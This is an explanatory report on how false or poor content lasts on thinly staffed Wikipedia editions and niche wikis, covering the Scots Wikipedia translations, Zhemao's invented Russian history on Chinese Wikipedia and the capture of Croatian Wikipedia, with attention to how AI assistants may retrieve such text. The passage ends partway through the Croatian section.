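# False content on thinly staffed Wikipedia editions and niche wikis, and its retrieval by AI assistants

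## How Wikipedia's language editions and independent wikis are run

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write in more than 340 languages. Each language has a separate encyclopedia, called a language edition, with its own articles, editors and rules. Each edition relies on its own volunteers to find and remove false text. The largest editions have many thousands of people who might do this, but some have a few dozen, and a false article can remain in those for years. An AI assistant that searches the web in several languages may then retrieve the article and repeat it to someone who could not read the original. The same can happen with niche wikis, which are independent sites that fans and hobbyists maintain about a single game, fictional world or subject.

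Wikipedia's English edition opened on 15 January 2001, and German, Catalan and French editions followed within ten weeks. By late 2025, Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, hosts every edition and maintains the servers and software, but its staff do not write the encyclopedia.

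### Separate encyclopedias, separate rules

Each language edition has its own articles rather than translations of a shared set. The same river may have an article several pages long in one edition, a two-sentence article in another, and none in a third. English, the largest edition, holds about a tenth of all Wikipedia articles and lacks millions that other editions have. Many editors start an article by translating one from another edition, but later edits to one version, including corrections, do not carry over to the other.

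*Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak, 2022) lists three content policies that all the language editions share: articles must keep a neutral point of view, be verifiable, and contain no original research. Other rules and practices vary. Editors on different editions disagree about what counts as a reliable source. Most editions let people edit without an account, but the Portuguese edition requires one. Many smaller editions offer the built-in translation tool widely, while the English edition limits it to a select group of editors.

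Each edition's community alone decides its policy on bots, programs that edit automatically, as a Foundation spokesperson told Wilson in 2020 for *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*. In the 2010s Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist, offered three editions Lsjbot, a program that writes short articles from databases. Swedish editors agreed to it but later changed their minds. Editors of the edition in Waray, a language of the Philippines, could not reach a consensus. The bot kept running on the edition in Cebuano, another Philippine language. The English edition had some 36,000 bot-made articles about places by 2005, but since 2010 its policy has ruled out nearly all such bots.

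Editors of each edition also choose their own administrators, volunteers who can delete pages, protect them from editing and block accounts, under rules that the edition sets itself. The Chuvash edition elects its two administrators, and its arbitration committee can remove one who uses the administrator tools fewer than 25 times in six months. Administrators' powers are for maintenance, not fact-checking, and in principle their views on what an article should say weigh no more than any other editor's.

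### From a saved edit to a review

On most Wikipedia editions, an edit becomes public as soon as it is saved, and no one has to approve it. If someone changes the founding date of a town, for example, the software keeps the old version in the page's history and adds the edit to "recent changes", a running list of every edit on that wiki. A volunteer who is patrolling (reviewing recent edits to undo bad ones) may compare the two versions and revert the change, restoring the earlier text. The new date stays if nobody checks it, or if the person who does can't tell whether it is wrong.

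Filters can stop some bad edits before they appear, and an extension called Flagged Revisions lets an edition hide a change from readers until someone has reviewed it. Editions differ widely in which of these tools they have, and Johnson and Lescak note that smaller and younger ones generally lack tools.

Small editions can be less of a target for vandals, according to the same paper. On a quiet wiki, one conscientious person could probably also read the whole list of recent changes every day, but that person may be the only one checking. Once a false edit has dropped off the list, finding and fixing it depends on a reader who happens to open the page, knows the subject and bothers to act.

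### Who can step in from outside

Stewards rank above local administrators. They are volunteers whom the whole Wikimedia community elects each year, and they can use any permission on any Wikimedia wiki. The Signpost (2011), the English edition's newspaper, described their job as carrying out what a community has agreed and dealing with emergencies, such as a vandal active on several wikis. A steward can act as an administrator on a wiki that has none, but except in emergencies, stewards leave the work to local people who have the necessary powers. The group is small; in 2010 the community confirmed 26 of the 31 sitting stewards and elected eight more.

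Stewards do not arbitrate or mediate disputes. An editor with a grievance on a small wiki must first try to settle it there. If that fails, the editor can open a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, the site where the communities coordinate, but its success depends on enough outsiders taking an interest.

Global administrators, also called global sysops, do much of the daily work and specialise in fighting vandalism across editions. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track planned changes, describes "a long tail of Wikipedias with very few active administrators or patrollers". On these wikis, global editors, who watch dozens or hundreds of wikis at a time, do a substantial part of the work against vandalism.

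Nobody can read all of Wikipedia's hundreds of languages, but an outsider can recognise a blanked page, an advertisement or a run of obscenities in almost any script. A fluent paragraph that puts a battle in the wrong century looks like any other contribution, and catching it takes someone who knows the language and preferably the history. Outside help is therefore probably more effective against crude vandalism than against plausible falsehoods.

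The Wikimedia Foundation owns the servers and could in theory impose almost anything, but it ordinarily leaves content to the volunteers. It told Wilson that it tries to narrow the gap between editions with "tools, resources, and partnerships". A long-time global administrator with the username Vermont acknowledged that the Foundation does outreach but saw no real effect on the social and economic conditions that keep people from contributing.

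### Why the article count hides the staffing

The Cebuano edition is the second largest Wikipedia, with over six million articles, almost all of them created by Lsjbot. Johansson picked a subject, found a database that covered it (GeoNames, for places) and wrote a few hundred sentence templates with gaps in them. *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025) gives the example "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family". The bot filled in the gaps and saved the page, without using the kind of language model behind today's assistants. It produced about four million articles on geography and a couple of million on plants and animals.

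According to an early 2020 count in Wilson's article, the bot had created 5,331,028 of the edition's 5,378,570 articles, or 99.12%. No human was among the ten most active editors. The edition had six administrators and either 14 or 148 active users (the article gives both numbers). In late 2026 it had more than 200 active users.

Gujarati has far fewer articles, about 30,800 as of May 2026, with 84 editors active in the past month and 3 administrators, according to a July 2026 talk that its author published on Diff, the Wikimedia blog. The talk argues that people count articles when they should count the humans available to notice and revert a bad edit. By that measure, Cebuano and Gujarati are much closer to each other than to English.

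| Edition | Articles | Active editors in a month | Administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (late 2026) | about 7.27 million | about 253,600 | about 815 |
| Cebuano (late 2026) | about 6.12 million | 200 to 250 | 6 (in early 2020) |
| Gujarati (May 2026) | about 30,800 | 84 | 3 |

English Wikipedia has about 29 articles for each active editor, Gujarati about 370, and Cebuano roughly 25,000 to 30,000. The number of articles per administrator is similar in English (roughly 8,900) and Gujarati (roughly 10,300), but that similarity is misleading. English has 815 administrators, so someone who knows about a subject such as medieval trade or cricket is almost always available. Gujarati has only three, who can all be unavailable at once or unfamiliar with the same subject.

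Even the number of active editors overstates how well an edition is staffed. According to Pew Research Center, Wikipedia defines an active user as anyone with an account who has made at least one edit in the last 30 days. That includes people who fixed one comma and stewards who only reverted vandalism, who are not necessarily there to check facts.

Content on a thinly staffed edition can still be accurate. Volunteers found grammatical and sometimes factual errors in the Cebuano pages, which Phiddian attributes to imperfect translation, since Johansson is not fluent in Cebuano and his wife helped him with the templates. But Wilson found most of the sample he looked through "surprisingly well constructed". Josh Lim, an editor of other Philippine editions who has many complaints about bots, told Phiddian that the underlying facts are true. The worry is that errors may go uncorrected, because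 there are too few editors to maintain six million pages and few local readers to help them. Cebuano Wikipedia gets tens of thousands of views a month from the Philippines, compared with more than 100 million for English Wikipedia.

In 2018, someone proposed deleting the whole Cebuano edition. The proposal failed, and the official Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed it. Editors of the Tagalog edition, on their own initiative, deleted short articles so that they could maintain the rest. Their edition once had about 80,000 articles and now has about 51,000.

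According to the talk on Diff, the Wikipedia article on many of the smallest wikis is the only reference work in the language. A reader who doubts it has nothing else in that language to check it against.

### How niche wikis differ

Many niche wikis use MediaWiki, the same software as Wikipedia, and can look much like it, including the edit button and page history, but they are managed differently. Some are hosted by a company such as Fandom, and others run on a server that one enthusiast pays for. The founder or a few regular contributors usually write the rules and grant administrator rights.

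Those rules often don't require sources. On a wiki about a video game, the game itself is the source, and an editor who has just finished it writes down what happened. Some wikis exist to collect invented material, such as the histories of imaginary countries, so an encyclopedia's sourcing rule would make no sense for them.

The larger difference is in how disputes can be appealed. An editor who loses an argument on a small Wikipedia can take it to Meta-Wiki, though the result is uncertain. A typical niche wiki has no higher body that hears appeals about content. The owner settles disputes, and if the owner has lost interest, they go unresolved. A host may remove illegal or abusive material, but this doesn't involve judging whether a sentence is true.

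Whether anyone oversees a niche wiki depends on its host. Miraheze, a wiki host outside the Wikimedia family, has its own stewards. A 2024 version of its policy gives them authority over any wiki on the service and has them work with communities on local disputes and disruptive behaviour. Under another Miraheze policy, *Wiki creators*, the volunteers who set up new wikis at users' request must apply a content policy that covers the whole host, and a steward can remove volunteers who repeatedly ignore it.

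### Two routes into an assistant

Text from any of these sites can reach an AI assistant through training or retrieval. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text, and the model retains some of it in a form that nobody can easily look up or correct. Johnson and Lescak think that many, perhaps all, large language models have made extensive use of Wikipedia in training, and that almost all the training sets include every article, regardless of quality and subject. In retrieval, the assistant searches for documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model that writes the answer. Some assistants do this by calling a tool instead of opening a web page, and Diff mentions one such tool that works on any MediaWiki site, including small ones. Removing a false paragraph doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, but an assistant that fetches the page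 afresh will get the corrected version. Retrieval, the main concern in what follows, therefore depends on the state of the page on the day of the question, and so on how many people look after it. Whether an assistant reaches a small edition also depends on its language preference, the tendency to favour sources in certain languages regardless of their quality.

### Four kinds of false content

"False content" covers several quite different things, including hoaxes and honest errors. A hoax is text that its author knows is false and wants readers to believe. An honest error is a mistake by someone trying to get it right, such as a misread source or a wrong database entry that a bot copies into an article.

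Bad translation is a separate problem, because it can introduce errors into accurate content. In an example Wilson gives from a consultation of Wikimedia editors, Google Translate could turn "village pump", the name of English Wikipedia's general discussion page, into Portuguese for "bomb the village". Most mistranslations are harder to spot. The English edition's translation guide calls an unedited machine translation, left as an article, "worse than nothing".

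Labelled fiction is text that its author openly presents as invented. For example, a fan wiki may give the year an emperor died, under a notice that the emperor is a character in a series of novels. The statement is correct about the novels and doesn't mislead anyone who reads the notice. It becomes false information only when a person or program repeats it without the notice.

Volunteers respond differently to each kind. They may block a hoaxer and look for sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that one person runs while posing as other people. A newcomer who misread a source needs a correction and perhaps some encouragement, and a fan wiki with a clear notice has nothing to fix. But readers can seldom tell from the sentence alone which kind it is. The evidence is in the page history, the author's other edits or a notice at the top of the page, and a retrieval system that passes on a single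 paragraph can omit all of it.

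## Scots Wikipedia: thousands of articles in a language the author did not speak

Scots is a language of lowland Scotland, closely related to English and separate from Scottish Gaelic. Verdict reports that it had about 1.5 million speakers at the 2011 census, and The Herald reports that almost all of them also understand English fluently. The Scots edition of Wikipedia opened in June 2005. By August 2020 it had about 58,000 articles, and an American teenager who did not speak Scots had created more than a third of them.

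He started in about 2013, at the age of 12, though published dates conflict. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) says he started at 12 in around 2008 and stopped in 2018. But it also gives his age in 2020 as 19, and someone who was 12 in 2008 would have been 24 by then. Verdict's dates, 2013 to 2020, fit his age better and match the seven years of work that The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) describes.

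He took passages from English Wikipedia and replaced the words one at a time with entries from a dictionary. On his user page, he rated his own Scots at 2 out of 5 at one time and 3 out of 5 at another. The Signpost thought 1 was more accurate. He also became one of the edition's administrators. Verdict and the Scots Language Centre describe him as well-meaning, and the Centre says he sincerely wanted to promote the language.

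On 25 August 2020 a Reddit user called Ultach posted about the articles in a forum on Scotland, and newspapers reported the story within a day or so. The editor apologised and stopped editing for a time. Some people attacked him personally, which Wikimedia UK, the charity that supports Wikipedia in Britain, publicly regretted.

### English grammar under Scots spelling

Boing Boing's *Almost every article on the Scots version of Wikipedia* (2020) quotes the opening of the article on villages, which begins "A veelage is a clustered human settlement or community". The opening describes a village as larger than a hamlet and smaller than a "toun", "wi a population rangin frae a few hunder tae a few thoosand".

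Of the full sentence's 34 words, 23 are plain English. Each of the other 11 stands where the English word would, such as "frae" for "from", "tae" for "to" and "smawer" for "smaller". Replacing them with the English words produces a normal English encyclopedia sentence without any reordering. Several of the substitutes, such as "frae" and "toun", are good Scots, but a Scots speaker defining a village would not necessarily build the sentence this way or use the phrase "clustered human settlement".

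Word-for-word substitution also produced plain mistakes. The Herald quotes a line in which Charles V ruled the Holy Roman Empire "and an aw Spain". The dictionary gives "an aw" for "also", but the phrase literally means "and all" and is used more like "as well", so it belongs after "Spain". Mental Floss quotes Ultach, who summed up the writing as "poorly spelled English with the odd Scots word thrown in haphazardly".

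### How much of the edition he wrote

Published figures for his share range from a third to nearly everything, mostly because they count different things. The Reddit post's title exaggerated it as "almost every single article". *Word frequencies*, a page by a volunteer in the later clean-up, gives around 20,000 articles created by him out of 57,950, or 35%. A higher count, nearly 23,000, is 40% of the same total. The reported figure of "a third" is one of these percentages rounded down. "Almost half" is too high for either, unless it was rounded up generously or includes some articles that other people started and he expanded.

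According to Verdict, he had probably affected most of the edition's pages. This broader category includes every page he created or changed. Verdict inferred the share from the number of edits he made, which it put at over 100,000, while *Word frequencies* gives over 200,000 in eight years. The larger figure is roughly 70 edits a day, so on many days anyone patrolling the edition would have been looking mainly at his work.

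### Why it lasted seven years

People had complained about Scots Wikipedia for a long time. In 2008, about five years before the author started editing, the literary editor of Scotland on Sunday called it "convoluted at best, and an absolute parody at worst". The Signpost also found poor and ungrammatical Scots in articles the author had never touched. His pages didn't stand out because the site had little good writing to compare them with.

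The early complaints were also easy to discount because they were mixed with contempt for Scots itself. A Conservative politician dismissed the edition in 2008 as a "cheap attempt at creating a language", and the director of the Dictionary of the Scots Language defended it against people who "try to do it down". By 2014 a Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the edition, believing it was a practical joke. An editor who did not know Scots could easily have assumed that someone complaining about bad Scots didn't think Scots was a language.

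According to the Scots Language Centre, Scots speakers had been pointing out for years that something was wrong. Someone also raised the problem on the editor's talk page earlier in 2020. A commenter in a MetaFilter discussion, *The problem is that this person cannot speak Scots* (2020), quotes his answer: "Never thought about that, I'll keep that in mind."

On a larger edition, another editor would probably have taken the complaint further, but Scots Wikipedia had hardly anyone to do so. According to The Signpost, any real community of Scots speakers had left the edition by 2012. The people who still visited occasionally were not native speakers, and the articles seemed Scots enough to them. The Herald reported that in 2020 the edition's administrator admitted it had no Scottish contributors at the time. A page of bad Scots also would not have looked like vandalism to patrollers from outside.

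Readers probably did little to catch the problem either. A Scots speaker who wants to know about Charles V can read the much longer English article instead.

His position as an administrator played a smaller part than some coverage suggested, because he did the damage through ordinary edits that anyone with an account could have made. The Signpost reported that nobody had alleged any misuse of administrator tools, and said that the media had misunderstood the role. One MetaFilter commenter assumed that he could ban anyone who tried to fix the articles. However, he and MJL were the edition's only active administrators, so he was one of the two people best placed to question the articles he was writing.

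### The clean-up

MJL answered questions and asked for help on Reddit. The arguments about what to do, at first scattered, moved to a request for comment on Meta-Wiki. In the first week, the option with the most support was a bot that would undo the author's changes in bulk. MJL also told Verdict that mass deletion was being considered.

Meanwhile more than 100 people, many of them Scots speakers, offered to rewrite articles, and the Scots Language Centre's director, Michael Dempster, offered to coordinate their work. Volunteers held a two-day editing event at the end of August and another, on places, a month later. Thomas (2020), who describes the work from Wikimedia UK's side in *Scots Wiki*, calls the first event's statistics "quite incredible", though she notes that they include bulk edits made with a semi-automatic tool. The edition gained new Scots-speaking administrators and a policy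 on which subjects deserve an article, and its editors discussed spelling and dialect. Dempster put an eight-hour introduction to Scots online for free.

Some of those bulk edits corrected spelling. The volunteer behind *Word frequencies*, who admits to only a passing knowledge of Scots, obtained a list of how often each word occurred in the edition on 1 August 2020. Other volunteers used it to find the teenager's most common spellings and replace them automatically, which removed "keeng", his word for "king". A month later "ceety" and "aurie" were still among the twenty most common words found in the Scots edition but not the English one, and the first volunteer doubted that they belonged there. The larger problem is that respelling can't repair grammar, so a program that corrects all 11 altered words in the village sentence still leaves an English sentence.

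To repair a page properly, a Scots speaker has to rewrite it. There were so few speakers and so many pages that the volunteers ended up deleting most of his articles.

| Date | Articles in the Scots edition |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 55,000 |
| August 2020 | about 57,950 |
| 2021 | about 40,000 |
| August 2022 | about 41,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 34,043 |

The edition has lost nearly 24,000 articles, or 41%, since the exposure. This is close to the number he created, but the match is partly chance, since the totals also reflect new articles and deletions of other people's work.

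The edition was still short of editors after pages were deleted. In a later appeal for volunteers, Thomas counted 20 to 30 active editors for just over 40,000 articles. That is about 1,300 to 2,000 articles per editor, several times as many as on the Gujarati edition. In January 2022, when she announced that the usual two-day editing event would run for a week, Thomas wrote that the edition needed more editors in the long term. It had three administrators in late November 2026.

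### What researchers feared for language technology

Two days after the Reddit post, Rivero (2020), in *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem*, asked language technologists how the articles might affect software. Scots has little digital text, so Wikipedia may be a large part of what developers have for building spell checkers, translation programs and voice assistants. A model could learn Scots mainly from the teenager's version. David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said that problems like this were already affecting the quality of the tools researchers could build for speakers of such languages. He regarded the Scots case as unusual and said that uncorrected machine translation was a more common problem.

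Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University also pointed to testing. Developers often measure language models against Wikipedia text, so tools for languages with good Wikipedias keep improving while others fall behind. Bad reference text could even make the scores misleading, since a program that wrote good Scots might score below one that reproduced the errors.

*Mining Wikidata for Name Resources for African Languages* (2021) reports that at least one widely used language model, Multilingual BERT, was trained on the articles, and that the same problems reached Wikidata, the database of facts and names that the Wikipedia editions share. *ParaNames* (2022) repeats the passage almost word for word, so the two papers count as one source. The passage calls Scots "an extreme example" of bad data reaching later systems, but doesn't measure how much worse the model's Scots became. Google researchers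 released Multilingual BERT before the exposure, so the deletions since 2020 came too late for it. They do help later models, such as any that Wikilangs' *Scots* collection adds to its small language models, which train specifically on Scots Wikipedia.

*Word frequencies* reports a suspicion that the invented spellings also spread to people. It says that an online Scots dictionary is believed to have taken words from Wikipedia, that some of them then appeared in a Scottish Parliament document in Scots, and that Scots Wikipedia later cited the document. The evidence for this is thin. The teenager took words from an online dictionary himself, so a spelling found in both Wikipedia and a dictionary could have been copied in either direction. *Word frequencies* also notes that a north-eastern author used one of the suspect words, "conseeder", in 1996.

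### Wrong language, mostly right facts

The teenager started from English Wikipedia, so most of the factual claims in his articles were as accurate as the English originals. His article on the Minotaur says the creature lived in a labyrinth that Daedalus and Icarus designed for "Keeng Minos o Crete", and that Theseus killed it. This account of the myth is correct, although "Keeng" is the wrong Scots spelling of "king". An assistant that retrieved this page to answer a question in English about the Minotaur would give a correct answer, but it would make mistakes if someone asked it how to write "king" in Scots or asked for a paragraph in the language.

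One exception is the line that calls Charles V "king o the Holy Roman Empire", when he was its emperor. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the error came from the English text or the translation. Verdict also found the author's work on the page about the US presidential election, where a translation can become false if nobody updates it.

The complaints in 2020 were about grammar and vocabulary, and the case is not an example of an assistant repeating an invented fact. It does show how few competent readers the edition had, and the same few people would have had to catch a false date. A false date might have been easier to catch, though, because anyone who reads English can follow most of these articles and compare them with the English versions, but only someone who knew Scots could judge the language.

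## Chinese Wikipedia: ten years of invented Russian history

Chinese Wikipedia has more than a million articles and thousands of active editors, so it had no general shortage of competent readers, as Scots Wikipedia did. An editor who called herself Zhemao still filled part of it with invented history. She began in 2010 by embellishing the history of China's Qing dynasty and turned to Russia in 2012. Her main account created 206 articles, mostly about medieval Russia, and she added false details to many others. In June 2022 Yifan, a Chinese fantasy novelist looking for ideas, worked out that much of her writing was fiction and explained why on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

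The articles described battles, princes, clothing, money and eating utensils in dry, encyclopedic prose. According to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, she wrote several million words. Her longest article, nearly as long as a novel, covered three 17th-century Tatar uprisings that never took place and included a map she had drawn. Another showed pictures of rare coins, which she attributed to Russian archaeologists.

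### The silver mine at Kashin

Kashin is a real town in the Tver region, north of Moscow. Tver was an independent principality from the 13th to the 15th century and had a long, often bloody rivalry with Moscow. The Chinese article on the Kashin silver mine added a cause for the fighting.

According to the article, Russian peasants discovered the silver in 1344. The mine grew into one of the largest in the world, with about 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen, and made the princes of Tver rich. The dukes of Moscow tried to seize it in a series of wars. After Tver fell, Moscow and its successors kept mining until the silver ran out in the mid-18th century. The article also described the local soil, the layout of the mine and the refining process.

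| Part of the story | Status |
|---|---|
| The town of Kashin | Real |
| The principality of Tver and its rivalry with Moscow | Real |
| The silver mine and its 40,000 workers | Invented |
| The wars over the mine | Invented |
| The paper cited for medieval mining methods | About automated mining in the 21st century |

Sixth Tone dates the wars over the mine to 1305 to 1485. A July 2022 Vice report, which Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia* quotes at length, dates the mine's discovery to 1344. If Sixth Tone and Vice both relayed the articles correctly, Moscow began fighting over the mine 39 years before its discovery.

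Yifan believed the article at first and followed its links to the wars, the aristocrats and the engineers. He began to doubt it when he compared the Chinese articles with Russian Wikipedia, where the matching articles were shorter or did not exist. Some of the people in the Chinese articles appeared in neither the Russian nor the English edition.

This comparison could not prove a hoax, because a Chinese enthusiast could honestly write a longer article on a Russian subject than any Russian has. But Russian editors were very unlikely to have overlooked one of the world's largest mines and a 180-year conflict over it in their own country.

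The references confirmed that the history was invented. A footnote to a passage on medieval mining led to the paper on automated mining, and other footnotes cited pages or editions of books that did not exist. Yifan also showed the story to Russian speakers, who could not find her lengthy battles in Russian historical records.

The mixture of real and invented details also led Sixth Tone to assume at first that the town was as fictional as the mine. It spelled the town's name "Kashen", following Zhemao's Chinese version. Its staff learned of the mistake from Meduza, a Russian-language news site, which they read through Google Translate. *Woman Writes Fake Russian History On Wikipedia For Over A Decade* (Felton, 2022) contains the same misspelling.

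### Three years or twelve

Vice reported that Zhemao had written her 206 articles since 2019, while Sixth Tone reported that she wrote them over more than ten years. The difference probably comes from her use of several accounts. The Chinese community's investigation, which Felton quotes, found that a separate account had been used to falsify history since 2010. Felton translates its name as "The studious rookie" and traces the edits back to at least 17 January of that year. It seems that the 206 articles belong to the later Zhemao account alone and that the longer period covers all the accounts together.

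The start date of the Russian material is less clear. Sixth Tone puts it in 2012, when she edited the article on Alexander I, the early 19th-century tsar. The community's investigation gives 2010 for modern Russian history and, more tentatively, 2015 for the history of the Russian Empire. Alexander ruled that empire, so the 2012 and 2015 dates conflict unless her first edits to his article were accurate.

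It is also unclear whether she made all the early edits. Vice reported that one of the accounts dated back to 2010 but came under her control only in 2019. If the false Qing history came from that account, someone else may have written part of what the press attributed to her. Sixth Tone, however, attributes the edits from the whole period to her.

If Vice is right about 2019, the articles under her main account, including the one on the mine, were online for at most about three and a half years, and she would have created about five a month. False details in the Qing articles could have been online for up to twelve years.

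### From translation to invention

Zhemao explained herself in an apology on her English Wikipedia account in June 2022. She was a housewife with a high school education, and according to Vice she spoke neither English nor Russian. She had wanted to learn about history but could not read the scholarly articles, so she put sentences through a translation tool and made up whatever she could not understand.

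She wrote that she had created most of the false articles to fill gaps left by the first few, and quoted a saying that "in order to tell a lie, you must tell more lies." She was reluctant to delete the text once it had grown long.

By this account, the hoax started as bad machine translation. Guessing at the meaning of a garbled sentence is closer to an honest error, since the person may sincerely believe the guess. Misreading can't explain the later articles, which cited a nonexistent edition of a book and invented a mine with 40,000 workers. Her letter is the main evidence for her motives, and she had been lying about herself for years, but her account fits the articles, which mixed real research with fantasy.

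### What the reviewers checked

Volunteers on the Chinese edition looked at her work, but one of them, Yeh Youchia, told Vice that they check new content only for blatant plagiarism and proper sources. The remark also appears in The Western Journal's *Chinese Housewife Implicated in 206 False Encyclopedia Articles*. Her articles could pass both checks because she had made up the stories herself, so a search for copied text would find nothing, and the articles had footnotes.

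Neither check compares the article with its sources. To do that, a reviewer would have had to find a cited book and read the cited page, often in Russian. Felton reports that Zhemao cited books that did not exist as well as real books whose pages did not support her claims. She also cited a nonexistent Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's *History of Russia from the Earliest Times*, a real 29-volume work. A reviewer who looked up the title would have found a famous work, and one who could not find the translation might have assumed that it was rare.

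Wikipedia can't simply refuse such sources, because much of the scholarship on medieval Tver exists only in Russian, and a good deal of it is not online. So editors are used to trusting that a contributor has read an obscure book and reported it fairly, and most of the time the contributor probably has.

Even with the language barrier, a reviewer who knew no Russian history could have noticed that a paper on automated mining in the 21st century was an odd source for medieval mining methods. Apparently nobody followed that footnote, or thought much of it, until Yifan did.

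John Yip, a veteran editor of the Chinese edition, told Vice that the articles were of high quality and so interconnected that they formed "a system that can exist on its own". A reader who doubted that the mine existed could follow links to articles about the wars and find princes fighting over it. Some of those princes were real, so checking other sources would confirm some of the details.

Her invented biography gave other editors a further reason to trust her. On her profile, she described herself as the daughter of a Chinese diplomat in Russia and the wife of a Russian. She also claimed a doctorate in world history from Moscow State University. Her profile included a petition, supposedly by her husband, about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Wikipedia does not routinely check such claims. An editor's credentials are not supposed to count as evidence for an article's content, but someone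 reviewing a long article on medieval Tver may well have relied on them. Engadget compared the case with that of Essjay, an English Wikipedia editor whose academic credentials were found to be false in 2007.

She also ran at least four sockpuppets. One posed as a doctoral student at Peking University who specialised in Russian history and knew Zhemao personally. At least once, she used one of her accounts to talk to another. In her apology she called the sockpuppets imaginary friends she had made up because she was lonely and her husband was often away. They made it look as if other knowledgeable people had read her work and found nothing wrong.

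By early 2022 she was respected enough that a veteran editor gave her a barnstar, an award Wikipedia editors use to thank one another. A few months later, after the hoax was exposed, Yip said she had "single-handedly invented a new way to undermine Wikipedia".

### How her work reached other editions

One of her articles was about the Soviet Union's deportation of Chinese people in the 1920s and 1930s. Chinese Wikipedia's editors made it a featured article, a status given to an edition's best work after other editors review it. Translations then appeared in the English, Arabic and Russian editions.

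The subject of Zhemao's article is real, unlike the mine. The Wilson Center's *Chinese in Peril in Russia*, an introduction to Soviet documents about the Chinese quarter of Vladivostok, describes the persecution and deportation of Koreans and Chinese in 1936–38. It adds that such practices were common in the Russian Far East well before then. Any false material in the article must therefore be in the details, such as the number of people deported, the order of events or the contents of a cited book.

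It is still unclear which details, if any, were false. The press coverage counts the article among her major works but does not identify any invented claims in it. Given how she worked elsewhere, an editor would have to check every statement against its source rather than judge the article by its featured status or its author.

The English edition has kept an article on the deportations. Its editors have since added research published in 2023 and 2025, so the current text is more than a translation of hers. The press did not describe how the Arabic and Russian editions responded. Corrections to the Chinese article would not have carried over to them. The Russian edition's editors had the advantage of being able to read the Russian sources directly.

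At least one outright hoax also existed in English, an article about a siege of Borovsk, a town south-west of Moscow.

Translation weakens the comparison that first made Yifan suspicious. The Russian edition was a useful check because its editors had written their articles independently of Zhemao. If someone had translated the mine article into Russian, he would have found two long articles that agreed. A reader who compared the four language versions of the deportation article would have been comparing one text with its own translations. An AI assistant that retrieved all four would also need to know where each came from to see that they were not independent sources.

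### The clean-up

The Chinese edition's editors acted quickly. By 17 June 2022, they had deleted most of the invented articles and undone Zhemao's changes to existing ones, according to an official statement that Sixth Tone cites. They kept a few articles that other people had improved. They also permanently blocked all her accounts.

The work took longer where she had mixed fact with fiction. Yip and other volunteers went through her contributions to nearly 300 articles, and some wrote to outside experts for help. Sixth Tone reported a larger count, saying she created 206 articles and contributed to "hundreds more". The lower figure may cover only her main account. In July, a Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson told Vice that volunteers were still reviewing articles she might have affected.

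The official notice warned that false information might remain on the edition and might have spread to other platforms, though how far is unknown. The fabrications were exposed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of the news reports describes an AI assistant repeating the story of the mine. But models trained on earlier copies of the edition may have learned it.

The response outside Wikipedia was mostly admiring. People online urged Zhemao to publish a novel, and some called her China's Borges, after the Argentine writer whose story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius" features an invented world that enters an encyclopedia. But some editors of the Chinese edition warned that she had "shaken the credibility of the current Chinese Wikipedia as a whole". In 2021, less than a year before the exposure, the Foundation had banned several of the edition's editors in an unrelated case.

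### A large edition with few specialists

An editor said the Chinese site lacked writers who knew medieval Russia, according to Mezha.Media, a Ukrainian technology site that relayed Vice's report. This is one person's judgement, but it fits what happened. Many of the edition's users could read the articles, and some admired them, but only someone who also read Russian and knew the history of Tver could check them properly. Medieval Russia imported its silver, so a specialist would probably have been suspicious of a giant silver mine straight away.

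An edition can therefore be well staffed overall but thinly staffed on a particular subject. The number of articles per active editor, which clearly separates English from Cebuano, would not have revealed the problem here. To judge an article on the Kashin mine, a reader needs to know how many of that edition's editors could recognise a mistake in it, and no edition publishes that figure. Conversely, a small edition may be quite reliable on the history of its own region if its few editors know that history well.

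The Chinese edition's size did help once the hoax was public, because it had enough volunteers to review hundreds of articles in a few weeks, though they needed outside experts for some. Scots Wikipedia had about a hundred times as many articles to deal with, and it first had to recruit people who could read them.

More specialists might have caught Zhemao sooner, but Yifan, who exposed the hoax, was a novelist. He wanted to know more about a mine, so he checked the footnotes and asked people who could read Russian.

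## Croatian Wikipedia: control by a small group of administrators

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of like-minded administrators ran Croatian Wikipedia and slanted its articles towards the Croatian far right, especially on the Second World War and the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. People complained in public for about ten years, while administrators kept the false text and blocked editors who objected to it. On the Scots and Chinese editions, by contrast, volunteers began removing the bad articles soon after someone exposed them.

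Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, call this governance capture. They adapted the term from political economy, where "state capture" means that a company or faction has gained control of the institutions that make a country's rules. On a captured wiki, a minority controls who becomes an administrator, who gets blocked and how disputes end, so it can decide what the articles contain.

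Editors were complaining by about 2007 and journalists by 2010, according to *Croatian Wikipedia*, a report for The Signpost (Smallbones, 2021). In 2013 a Facebook page began publicising the most controversial articles. Croatia's education minister warned young people that year to avoid the edition because much of its content was falsified, but the group stayed in control for another seven years.

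### The 2021 assessment

The Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment of the edition in June 2021, after the group had lost power. An outside expert had started the investigation in February and wrote the report anonymously, presumably to avoid harassment. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the expert was a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian with decades of experience analysing organised disinformation. The expert examined articles and administrators' behaviour, and concluded that "ideologically driven users" had dominated the edition in breach of Wikipedia's basic principles.

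Many of the examples concern the Ustaša, the Croatian fascist movement that ruled the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi puppet state, from 1941 to 1945. Its regime killed hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents, many of them at the Jasenovac camp. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp".

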